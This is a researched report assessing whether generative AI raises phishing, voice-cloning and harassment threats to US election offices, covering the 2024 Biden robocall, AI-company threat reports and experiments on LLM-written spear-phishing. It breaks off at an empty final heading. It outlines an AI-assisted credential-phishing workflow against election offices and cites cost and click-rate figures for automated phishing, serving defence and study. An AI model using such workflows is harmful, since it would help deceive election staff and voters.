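# Does AI substantially raise cyber and impersonation threats to US election officials and infrastructure?

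## How election offices are attacked, and what was expected of AI before the 2024 vote

Election officials in the United States register voters, run polling places and count ballots. Since at least 2016, foreign intelligence services and unidentified hackers have tried to break into their accounts. During 2023 and 2024, federal agencies, researchers and many officials warned that generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images or video on request, would make such attacks cheaper and more convincing. Few people dispute that AI can help an attacker, but there is disagreement about whether it has substantially raised the danger to the people and systems that run elections or has mostly improved tricks that election offices had been dealing with for years.

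Each US state runs its own elections and has a chief election official, usually a secretary of state, but thousands of counties, cities and towns do most of the work. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023), a brief from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, nearly half of local election offices have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a third have no full-time staff. These offices often depend on another part of the county or town government for IT support.

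### What the offices hold, and how attackers reach it

Election infrastructure means the voter registration databases, the voting and counting equipment, the websites that publish results, and the offices and vendors that run them. The votes are fairly hard to tamper with. The Brennan Center estimated that 93 percent of voters used paper ballots in 2022, which officials can check machine counts against. Voter data, staff email and public trust in the office are easier targets.

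The best-documented way attackers get into election offices is phishing, in which they send a deceptive message to get the recipient to reveal a password, open a malicious file or follow a harmful link. Spear-phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or office, using facts about them. Days before the 2016 presidential election, Russian military intelligence attacked an election vendor, set up email addresses that looked like the vendor's, and sent malware to 122 local officials. The FBI later confirmed that the attackers had breached two county election departments. In Washington County, Florida, they reached voter files, though the Brennan Center knew of no evidence that they had tampered with the files or the vote count.

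Attackers can do the same by phone, posing as a colleague, a vendor or a state official to ask for a password or give a false order. Voice cloning, which uses AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular person, means the caller doesn't have to be a good mimic. By 2023 a recording of 30 seconds or less was enough to clone a voice, and most election officials speak in public as part of their job.

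In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker doesn't break into a website but sends it so much traffic that ordinary visitors cannot load it. Such attacks shut down websites at several state and local election offices in 2022, according to *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024). A flood of phone calls has much the same effect on a small office.

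Doxing is publishing someone's home address or other personal details in order to threaten them. In December 2020, a website appeared with death threats against US election officials. Hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard were almost certainly behind it, and they also published officials' personal information, according to *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024), a declassified memorandum from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

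### A baseline from October 2021

On 5 October 2021, emails with an attachment called "INVOICE INQUIRY.PDF" reached election officials in nine or more states, as well as representatives of the National Association of Secretaries of State. The attachment redirected them to a website that collected login details. The emails came from at least two addresses, one of which was a US government official's hijacked account. On 18 October, county election employees received fake invoices as Word documents from two addresses that purported to belong to US businesses. Another email followed on 19 October. The FBI described these emails in *Cyber Actors Target US Election Officials with Invoice-Themed Phishing Campaign* (2022) and judged that the similar attachments and close timing suggested a concerted effort. When the notice came out, it was unclear whether anyone had given up a password, according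 to CyberScoop's *Coordinated phishing campaign targeted election officials in nine states, according to FBI*.

The campaign came a year before the release of ChatGPT, so it is a fair sample of what attackers managed without a chatbot. The lure was generic enough to send to any office that pays bills. Much of its credibility came from a genuine government address, and better prose would not have added much. Attackers still relied on real government material in 2024. The *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024), a threat report written ahead of the general election, lists stolen election correspondence among the materials already in use. A language model can replace some of that theft by turning public facts about an office into a plausible message for every clerk in a state, at very little cost per message.

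### CISA's fact sheet of January 2024

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the federal agency that advises election offices on security. Its fact sheet *Risk in Focus* (2024), dated 18 January, divides the possible targets into election processes, offices, officials and vendors. CISA warned that attackers could use chatbots or generated voices to spread false information about when and where to vote. A caller could clone a staff member's voice to get sensitive administrative or security information from an election office. Attackers could also use AI tools to gather scattered public data about election officials for doxing, or make a fake video in which a vendor appears to question the security of election technology.

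Most of this had happened before in some form, and CISA based its central judgement on that. It wrote that for the 2024 election cycle, generative AI "will likely not introduce new risks" but may amplify existing ones by letting attackers work faster, more skilfully and for much less money. CISA did not estimate how much AI would amplify these risks.

If AI makes the lure more convincing but leaves the rest of the attack unchanged, defences that don't depend on someone spotting a bad lure remain as useful as before. CISA's advice therefore put phishing-resistant multifactor authentication near the top of its list. This type of login also requires a hardware key or device credential tied to the real site's address. A clerk fooled by a perfect imitation of the state's login page can still type in a password, but the key will not respond to the wrong site, and the password alone does not open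 the account.

CISA also recommended three email authentication standards. SPF lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, DKIM attaches a digital signature to each message, and DMARC specifies what the receiving system should do with mail that fails the checks. Together they make it hard to forge a sender's address, but they would not have stopped the most credible of the 2021 emails, which came from a real account. To protect against such emails and against cloned voices, CISA recommended confirming any request for sensitive information through a second channel and adopting a rolling passphrase, a changing code that only authorised staff know, especially while voting is under way. It also suggested CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out software, to defend against floods of automated requests.

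Little of this was new, as CISA itself pointed out. In a March 2022 notice, the FBI had told offices to use multifactor authentication and to confirm requests through secondary channels. It was unclear how many offices had done so. In an April 2023 Brennan Center survey of local officials, only 29 percent knew that CISA would scan their systems for weaknesses.

### Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies

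The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, was more worried. In a bulletin of 17 May 2024 to state and local officials, its intelligence office wrote that generative AI tools "likely provide" foreign and domestic actors with "enhanced opportunities for interference". *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* (Margolin and Pezenik, 2024) quotes a passage that includes attacks on election infrastructure among those opportunities. The office's analysts also thought the timing of a fake could matter as much as its content, because rebuttals take time.

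The same analysts considered a large-scale attack on the election "less likely", CNN (2024) reported from its own copy of the bulletin. They thought such an attack ran a higher risk of detection, and that the voting system was too decentralised for an attack on any single target to bring it down. They thought limited disruption in battleground areas was possible, for instance through a faked clip announcing that a polling station had closed.

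ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) describes Russia as the most prolific producer of AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, and Iran as using AI for social media posts and fake news articles. The intelligence agencies concluded that AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shape what the public believes, but they had not yet seen it revolutionise them. An ODNI official had called AI an "accelerant" in July (The Washington Times, 2024). An official at the September briefing used the same word and added that AI was "not yet a revolutionary influence tool" (Michigan Public, *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts*, 2024).

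The official said foreign actors had been slow to overcome three obstacles: getting around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without being noticed, developing sophisticated models of their own, and targeting and distributing the results well. Meanwhile, Russian operatives were getting attention with older methods, such as a staged video in which a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run.

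ODNI's assessment of AI concerned propaganda and did not settle whether anyone was using language models to phish county clerks. ODNI assessed threats to infrastructure separately, without reference to AI. Its *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) reported that the agencies had seen no foreign actor trying to interfere in the conduct of the election. They thought it would be very difficult to manipulate election processes on a scale that would change a federal result without detection. The memorandum declassified in October added that China, Iran and Russia could technically get into some election-related networks, but would probably refrain from disruptive attacks aimed at vote counts. ODNI's last update before the vote, the *Election Security Update* (2024) of 21 October, forecast more foreign posts on social media, some of them likely AI-generated.

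The agencies differed more in tone than in substance. All of them treated AI as a way to strengthen familiar methods, and both Homeland Security and ODNI cited decentralisation and the risk of detection as obstacles to anything large-scale. CISA and Homeland Security hedged their forecasts with "likely" and "may", while ODNI qualified its observations with "thus far" and "not yet".

### The Brennan Center's case for alarm

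The Brennan Center accepted that the attacks were old but still called generative AI "a major and immediate threat" to election offices and vendors in an October 2023 brief, the first in its series on AI and democracy. The brief's reviewers included Andrew Lohn and Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies the security effects of AI.

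AI was expected to reduce the work needed to phish election offices. Writing a good phishing message used to take a person who knew the language and had looked up the target. A language model does most of that work, so one attacker can reach many more offices, without the spelling mistakes that used to give such messages away. AI can also pull details about a workplace from the internet to make a request look genuine. Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, described generative AI to the Brennan Center as "an amplifier". Small offices with no security staff would be the most vulnerable to the extra attempts.

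As evidence that the rise had begun, the brief cites a 47 percent increase in phishing across the country in 2022, which the security company Zscaler attributed partly to AI. This is weak support, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year and the figure covers all phishing, not just phishing related to elections. The brief also notes that AI improves the filters that catch malicious email, and Jeremy Epstein of the National Science Foundation told the Brennan Center that the net outcome was "wildly uncertain".

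Its argument about public records requests is stronger, because AI would undo an existing defence. Since 2020, activists looking for proof of election fraud have copied and pasted the same requests to offices around the country. Because the requests are identical, a state office or association can draft one reply for all of them to use. With a language model, activists can word each request differently and spread the requests over many topics, so every small office has to write its own replies. Mark Earley, the elections supervisor of Leon County, Florida, told the Brennan Center that he feared AI would make an already difficult situation worse.

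In December 2023 the Brennan Center helped the office of Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, stage a two-day exercise on AI attacks. Participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties, and most were split into ten teams of eight to ten people. Each team had a budget too small to buy every protection on offer, and its purchases affected what happened to it. For example, a team that paid for anti-phishing training did not face the phishing attack. The organisers used free or cheap AI tools to make emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office, a recording of a state official citing a nonexistent court order to keep polling places open, and photographs that appeared to show an election official involved in a crime. Most participants learned only at the end of the second day that such material was fake. By then many had become suspicious and were asking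 callers for credentials and checking instructions in group chats with the secretary of state's office and the police.

The guide that Harris and colleagues published in May 2024 grew out of this exercise. One of its scenarios shows how an AI-assisted phishing attack might run:

1. The attacker collects facts about an office's staff from stolen databases and public social media.
2. A language model turns them into emails that read as if somebody had written each one by hand, with turns of phrase that suit the region.
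3. The emails appear to come from the secretary of state or the Department of Homeland Security, and tell officials to configure two-factor authentication for the state election system.
4. An official who complies enters a username and password on a fake site, and the attacker can try them on the real one.

The message tricks officials by requesting exactly what security agencies had been requesting. It would work best on an office that had not yet set up the second factor, because a stolen password would then be enough to get into the account. Harris and colleagues advise officials to ignore the instructions and report the message to the state's chief election office. They advise anyone who has already clicked to tell the IT department immediately.

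The Arizona exercise showed that people with no special skills could produce convincing material and that participants picked up good habits within two days. But it was training, and it did not measure how often officials fall for a cloned voice or a tailored email.

### What election officials had met, and what they feared

Harassment of election officials was already common before AI played a part. The Brennan Center invited 11,678 local election officials to take a survey in February and March 2024, and 928 responded. Its *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024), as corrected, found that 36 percent of respondents had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, and 14 percent had been threatened. (The center's *Poll of Election Officials Finds Concerns About Safety, Political Interference* first put the total at 38 percent; the center reweighted the data in 2025 after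 finding an error.) Only about one in twelve of those invited responded, so officials who had been mistreated may be overrepresented. Among those who reported threats, 62 percent had received one in person and 53 percent by phone, compared with 33 percent by email. A CISA official told Lawfare that officials had also faced bomb hoaxes, hazardous substances in the mail, and swatting, in which a fake emergency call sends armed police to an official's home.

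The survey did not measure how much officials feared AI. Its AI questions covered whether they used the technology (5 percent did), whether vendors had offered them AI products (11 percent), and whether government guidance on using it would help (31 percent said yes and 46 percent did not know). AI might contribute to some of the other problems that concerned them, such as doxing (39 percent) and bad-faith information requests (62 percent), but those answers do not measure either fear of AI harassment or how much of it occurred.

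Officials discussed AI directly in exercises that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, held between April and July 2024 in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio. Jackson, Weil and Adler (2024), in *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration*, found that AI mostly worsened old problems. Participants quickly dismissed one of the best-known fears, a faked call from the secretary of state that changes the rules for provisional ballots. They said that major policy changes do not arrive by personal phone call, and some would not believe such a change until colleagues in other jurisdictions had confirmed it in a group chat. They found it more plausible that someone would imitate a lesser-known local official in a call to temporary poll workers. They also thought a flood of AI-written complaints was likely.

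The officials were predicting how they would respond to a call they already knew was fake, which is easier than handling one on a busy election day. Their reasoning is persuasive for experienced staff with established channels, but it applies less to a poll worker hired for the day, as the officials themselves noted.

The exercises also covered possible AI harassment, including a scenario in which AI-generated phone calls delivered personalised threats to officials and their families, or warned board members not to certify the result. Jackson and colleagues call the threats to board members especially chilling because in some places they must meet in public at a known time, but add that AI is not strictly necessary for such threats. They also found that only 31 percent of election office websites used a .gov address, which is restricted to verified government bodies, so most offices lacked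 one of the simplest protections against lookalike sites.

Individual officials had different worries. Fontes told Dwyer and Herndon (2024), in *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway*, that his main concern for election day was the challenges his office had not yet faced, particularly generative AI, and that it was preparing for "everything except Godzilla". Deepfakes had already been used in US politics by then, in a January robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. In a 2023 interview with the Brennan Center, David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered whether the talk about AI's power was itself "fueling even more paranoia and confusion" about whether elections could be trusted.

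## What happened in 2024: the cloned Biden voice and the attacks on record

The best-documented use of AI in the 2024 campaign was a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice. Thousands of Democratic voters received it on the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, and it urged them not to vote on Tuesday. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone carriers, reconstructed the scheme from emails, text messages, payment records and an interview with the organiser.

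### How the New Hampshire robocall worked

The organiser was Steve Kramer, a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. Kramer had also had a contract to get Dean Phillips, one of Biden's Democratic challengers, onto the ballot in two other states, but said that the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) sets out what happened over the weekend:

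1. On Friday, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, for a Sunday-night robocall of about 25,000 calls.
2. On Saturday at 8:57 am, he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew AI tools. He had written it himself and put in the word "malarkey", a Biden favourite, because it "gets people's attention".
3. The acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, made the recording with software from the company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13 am. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.
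4. Kramer searched federal campaign filings for the treasurer of a group that was asking Democrats to write in Biden's name, and told Voice Broadcasting to display that person's number as the caller ID.
5. By 7:12 pm on Sunday, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

"It's important that you save your vote for the November election," the cloned Biden voice told voters, implying that if they voted in the primary they couldn't vote in November. Voice Broadcasting added a final sentence in a different voice, giving a number, also the treasurer's, to call to be removed from the list.

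The number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, according to Fortune (2024). The first puzzled recipient called her at about 6:17 pm, and ten more calls came in by eight. One woman told her she had received a call from President Biden. Sullivan left her dinner to start correcting the message, and reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

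A false caller ID changes only what the recipient sees. Each phone company in the chain still knows which customer gave it the call, so the calls could be traced, although Kramer had told the magician they couldn't be. The phone industry's tracing group identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for some of the calls. Lingo named its customer as Life Corporation, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. The FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter on 6 February, 16 days after the calls. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

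AI gave Kramer's robocall a president's voice, and with it his authority, for a small sum. The rest was ordinary telephony: a list of likely Democratic voters, a mass-dialling service and a spoofed number. Large deceptive robocalls had worked without voice cloning before. In 2020, two conservative hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

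It is unclear how many people the call kept from voting. Three voters who later sued had all realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). However, they are not a representative sample of the people who answered the call.

Kramer targeted voters, not election offices. He didn't ask a clerk for a password or give a clerk a false order, the tactics CISA had warned about in its fact sheet three days before the calls. Someone impersonating a secretary of state could use the same cheap voice cloning and spoofing on a clerk, but would probably have to hold a conversation, while Kramer only needed a recording.

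### The penalties, the trial and the lawsuit

The FCC responded quickly with a *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) on 8 February, confirming that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991's restrictions on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover cloned voices. Callers who use one need the recipient's prior consent, barring emergencies and certain exemptions, and must say who is responsible for the call. As the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), such calls remained legal, subject to the restrictions on any other artificial voice, so headlines announcing that the FCC had made AI voices in robocalls illegal overstated the ruling.

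The FCC ruling gives election offices little protection. The restrictions it describes cover home lines, mobile phones and certain special lines, such as emergency numbers, but not the ordinary desk phone in a county office. An AI system that called a clerk's mobile and chatted in the secretary of state's voice would need the clerk's consent, because the FCC refused to exempt technology that purportedly does the work of a live agent. But the FCC called cloned speech artificial because "a person is not speaking" it, so it is unclear whether the ruling applies when a person speaks and software changes their voice as they talk. The ruling does not apply to a human mimic. A consent rule is also unlikely to deter someone who is already committing fraud to steal a password.

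The FCC based Kramer's $6 million fine, issued in September 2024, on the Truth in Caller ID Act, not on the ruling. The act prohibits false caller ID intended to defraud or cause harm, whatever the message says. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The cloned voice helped to show that Kramer meant to deceive people, but the offence was spoofing the number, so he could also have been fined if a good impressionist had read the same script.

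The FCC also proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, which settled for $1 million in August 2024. The carrier agreed to check its customers more thoroughly and to follow strict rules for authenticating caller ID. Lingo had said in May that it had no part in producing the calls and had complied with federal rules.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. He could have faced decades in prison. At his trial in June 2025, he admitted arranging the calls but said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. He testified that he had thought, "This is going to be my one good deed this year" (CBS News, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He also argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned,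 was a meaningless straw poll. The jury acquitted him on all charges (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

The civil case had the opposite outcome. The League of Women Voters, a national organisation that promotes voting, sued in March 2024 with its New Hampshire branch and the three voters. They dropped Lingo from the case, and the court then denied them a preliminary injunction. According to the League, Life and Voice Broadcasting settled in 2025, promising a compliance plan to prevent similar calls and acknowledging that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters".

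Kramer never appeared in court, and in November 2025 the judge entered a default judgment against him on all four claims, under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws. The order bans him from similar conduct nationwide and awards each voter $7,500. The judge reached that amount by adding $500 under the federal telephone law to $2,000 under the state laws, then tripling the total because Kramer acted knowingly.

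The decision is a weak precedent, though the League's legal director called it a "critical" one. Nobody argued Kramer's side, and the court had to take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. Courts also disagree about whether private parties can sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act, and the magistrate judge assumed that they could without deciding the question. Kramer said he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. Nearly two years after the calls, the carrier was the only party known to have agreed to pay a penalty.

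On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to exempt political callers from the rule requiring prior consent for calls to mobile phones that use artificial or prerecorded voices. Its president, David McIntosh, argued that political speech deserved at least the same treatment as automated calls about deliveries and doctor's appointments. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Two weeks before the midterms, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

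### What AI companies found their users doing

A cloned presidential voice is easy to notice when it calls thousands of phones, but a phishing email drafted by a chatbot looks like any other email. Often only the company that runs the chatbot can tell that AI was used. Much of the public evidence about hackers' use of AI in 2024 therefore comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which companies describe malicious activity they have detected.

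In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models: two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft's *Staying Ahead of Threat Actors in the Age of AI* (2024) reports that the Iranian group got help with code and phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The North Korean group looked up defence experts and drafted text that was probably for phishing. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, researched satellite and radar technology. None of these examples concerned US election offices.

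The cases that did concern the US election mostly involved influence content. In August 2024 OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts used by an Iranian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-2035. The operation generated long articles for websites posing as American news outlets, some progressive and some conservative, and short comments for social media. In May OpenAI had described a Russian operation, which it nicknamed Bad Grammar, that used OpenAI's models to write political comments for Telegram, some aimed at Americans, and to debug the bot that posted them.

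OpenAI's *Influence and Cyber Operations* (October 2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations worldwide since the start of the year. The hacking cases included an Iranian group that asked about industrial control equipment and a suspected Chinese group that sent phishing emails to OpenAI's own staff. None involved phishing or breaking into a US election office.

OpenAI rated influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. It placed Storm-2035 at the low end of category two, meaning that the operation posted on several platforms but OpenAI saw no sign of real people sharing its material widely. Most of its social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI also said it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create substantially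 new malware. Microsoft reported in August that many of the influence groups it tracked had tried generative AI and then gone back to simple edits, misleading captions and fake logos.

These findings are useful, but their measures suit propaganda better than phishing. A fake article fails if nobody shares it, while a phishing email can succeed with a single reader. An attacker who uses a chatbot to write better English also doesn't need new malware.

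The reports also have gaps. OpenAI can see what people do with its own models, but not with a competitor's models or with models they run on their own computers. Careful users are harder to catch. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons both to look vigilant and to play down how much their products help criminals. The reports are good evidence that the activities they describe took place, but much weaker evidence that there were no others.

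### Serious incidents with no known AI

The most damaging known hack of the 2024 campaign was Iran's theft of documents from the Trump campaign. In *Iran Steps into US Election 2024 with Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Microsoft said that in June a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard had sent a phishing email to a senior official on a presidential campaign. The email came from the hijacked account of a former senior adviser and contained a link that passed through a site the hackers controlled. Microsoft did not name the campaign, but the Trump campaign said on 10 August that hackers had stolen its internal documents, and cited Microsoft's report.

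Google found that in May and June the same group tried to get into the personal email accounts of about a dozen people connected to Biden or Trump. The group got into the account of at least one well-known political consultant.

On 19 August ODNI, the FBI and CISA jointly attributed the compromise of the Trump campaign to Iran. In a second joint statement on 18 September, they said that the hackers had emailed excerpts of the stolen material to people then associated with Biden's campaign, and that they had no information that any recipient had replied. On 27 September the Justice Department announced charges against three Revolutionary Guard employees.

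None of these accounts attributes a role to AI. Google reported in January 2025 that the group had used Google's Gemini chatbot for phishing material, but it did not connect this to the campaign hack. A chatbot could have polished the emails without anyone outside the group knowing. But as with the fake invoices of 2021, sending the message from a stolen account made it more credible than good writing alone could have.

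Microsoft reported that in May another Iranian group compromised the account of a county government employee in a swing state through password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The account had minimal access, and Microsoft saw no sign that the hackers got any further. It could not tell what they were after, and it did not say whether the employee worked on elections. Microsoft did not mention AI, which adds little to password spraying because the attack doesn't involve writing messages or persuading anyone. Multifactor authentication is the usual defence.

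In October, Microsoft added that a third Iranian group had examined and lightly probed election-related websites in several swing states in April. Again, it did not attribute any of this to AI.

When federal agencies found that an operation had used AI, they said so. In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian network of 968 fake accounts on X, whose operators had used AI-enhanced software to create the personas. In October, ODNI, the FBI and CISA blamed Russia for a video that seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroying ballots marked for Trump. They did not mention AI in that case, and the video could be staged without it, by filming a person with fake ballots.

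The attack that most directly disrupted voting was even simpler. On Election Day, 5 November, polling places in several states, including Georgia, Michigan, Arizona and Wisconsin, received bomb threats by email. The FBI said that many appeared to come from Russian email domains and that it had found none of them credible. A Russian domain does not prove that the sender was in Russia or worked for its government. At least two polling places in Fulton County, Georgia, closed for about half an hour while police checked them, and a court extended voting hours to make up for the delays. The FBI did not suggest that anyone had used AI to write the threats, and officials have to take even a badly written bomb threat seriously.

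## Experiments on AI-written phishing and cloned voices, 2023 to 2026

Real attacks seldom show how much a chatbot helped, so researchers have sent people test phishing emails, some written by humans and some by language models, and compared their click-through rates (the share of recipients who click the link). None of the experiments described here tested election officials, and most recipients were students or university staff.

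### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

The experiments from before 2025 are now history, because they used models that newer ones have long overtaken.

In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate personalised emails for more than 600 British members of parliament, drawing on their Wikipedia pages. In one sample, GPT-4 posed as a constituent, mentioned that the MP came from a trade union family, and asked the MP to read an attached report on inequality. An email from GPT-3.5 cost less than a cent to generate, and Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 emails in under two hours for $10. Hazell never sent the emails, so the study did not measure a click-through rate, and the text of the emails is its only evidence that they were convincing.

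Hazell also argued that such low costs let attackers send personalised messages to less valuable targets as well. Those would include clerks in small counties.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) recruited 112 people in and around a university and sent each of them one of four emails offering a fake Starbucks gift card. The control was an existing phishing email. GPT-4 wrote the second email. Human experts wrote the third using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible and relevant, and the fourth combined GPT-4 with those rules. Among all participants, the click-through rates were 19 percent for the control, 30 percent for GPT-4, 69 percent for the human experts and 43 percent for the combination. Excluding those who never responded to anything, the rates were 28, 44, 79 and 81 percent.

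The experts clearly beat GPT-4 working alone. But everyone in each group received essentially the same email, so the experiment is better evidence about those four emails than about the four methods. GPT-4's email also left out the university's name, which a slightly different prompt would have fixed.

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, ran a much larger comparison, with about 9,000 employees of a public university. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the victim's own organisation, which gives it some credibility, as a hijacked government account did for the fake invoices of 2021. The AI-written emails could match the human-written ones, but the researchers did not tailor them to individual recipients.

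By the end of 2024, AI seemed to write phishing emails about as well as human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested emails on 101 people recruited through flyers and emails at universities. The click-through rate was 12 percent for the control email, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The AI looked up each recipient online and found accurate, useful information in 88 percent of cases. Researching and writing an email by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, while the automated version cost about four cents.

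### How far the 2024 result carries

Each group had only about 25 people, so 54 percent means 13 or 14 clicks, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 35 to 72 percent. The interval for the control email is about 4 to 29 percent. The AI emails did better than the control, but the experiment was too small to show that they were as good as the experts' email. A true gap of 25 percentage points between the AI and expert emails, in either direction, would fit the results.

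The control email was arbitrary. The researchers took spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. A well-written generic email might have done much better. The experts wrote a single email about interdisciplinary research jobs for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. We therefore can't tell from this result how the AI would have compared with experts who tailored every message.

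The participants were also easy to interest. They had signed up for a study, told the researchers their university and field, and agreed to receive what they thought was targeted marketing. Research jobs appeal to students. A county clerk gets different email and may be warier of it, but also has to open messages from strangers as part of the job.

Finally, Heiding and colleagues left what happens after a click, such as whether a password is stolen, to future research. They estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they had no good figure for how often a click makes money, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing. The estimate applies to criminals after money and is of little help in predicting what a foreign intelligence service would do.

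### Personalised emails at a larger scale, 2026

A far larger experiment found lower click-through rates and a clear advantage for human writers. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented in August at the USENIX Security conference, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The emails were part of the university's regular phishing training, and staff had been warned that some were coming.

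The researchers searched for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. AI personalised emails to 3,310 of them, and a senior researcher wrote individual emails to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The other 600, and all the employees without public information, received either a generic password-reset email written by a person or a generic survey invitation written by AI.

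The personalised AI emails had a click-through rate of 10.0 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for the generic AI email and 4.1 percent for the generic human-written one. Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalisation almost triples the rate. That comparison overstates the effect of personalisation, because most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online, and such people clicked on generic emails less often than colleagues who had some. Among employees with public information, the click-through rate was 6.0 percent for the generic AI email and 4.7 percent for the generic human-written one.

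On this fairer comparison, AI personalisation raised the click-through rate by about two thirds over a generic AI email. Only 18 people clicked on the generic AI email, so the increase is uncertain. It falls just inside or just outside the usual threshold for statistical significance, depending on whether one counts emails sent or delivered. The advantage over the two generic emails combined is clearer. Some of that advantage may have come from the subject matter, since the personalised emails were mostly about topics such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic human email resembled ones that staff had seen in earlier training.

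The individually written human emails got 24.2 percent. Even with only 100 people in that group, the difference from AI is unlikely to be due to chance. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 one, in which the experts had not tailored their email to each person. The Braunschweig researchers also used small open models that an attacker could run privately, and commercial models produced better profiles of the recipients in a small trial. A current model might well close some of the gap. But AI was already much cheaper, at less than three cents per email, while the 100 human emails took nearly 12 hours.

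More information about a person didn't make the AI emails more effective. Employees with a small or medium amount of public information clicked on 12.7 and 12.1 percent of the emails, but those with the most clicked on only 6.3 percent. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI was given long profiles, it paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details. People with large public profiles may also be more careful. A prominent official is therefore not necessarily the easiest person in an office to trick with an automated email.

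In *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues looked more closely at which personal details help a phishing email. They showed AI-generated phishing emails to 180 working adults in the United States, who knew the emails were fake. The least personalised emails mentioned only the person's workplace. The next level added a name and job title, the third added job responsibilities, and the most personalised also mentioned a coworker and a shared project.

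Participants said they would open the link in 31.9 percent of the least personalised emails and 43.0 percent of the most personalised ones. The two middle levels, at about 36 percent, were not clearly different from the lowest. When participants did not choose to open the link, the share of responses in which they said they would report the email fell from 37 to 28 percent as personalisation increased. If people behave the same way with real email, election staff might warn colleagues and neighbouring counties less often.

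Participants' answers may not predict what they would do with a real phishing email, because they only said whether they would click and nobody received anything in an inbox. They had also supplied the details used in the emails, so the AI had better information than an attacker would normally find. Personalisation helped when it matched how the person worked, but the AI still sometimes got the context wrong, which made people suspicious. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because they didn't write any, and others said that their employer would have called or used Microsoft Teams.

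### What a click-through rate means for an election office

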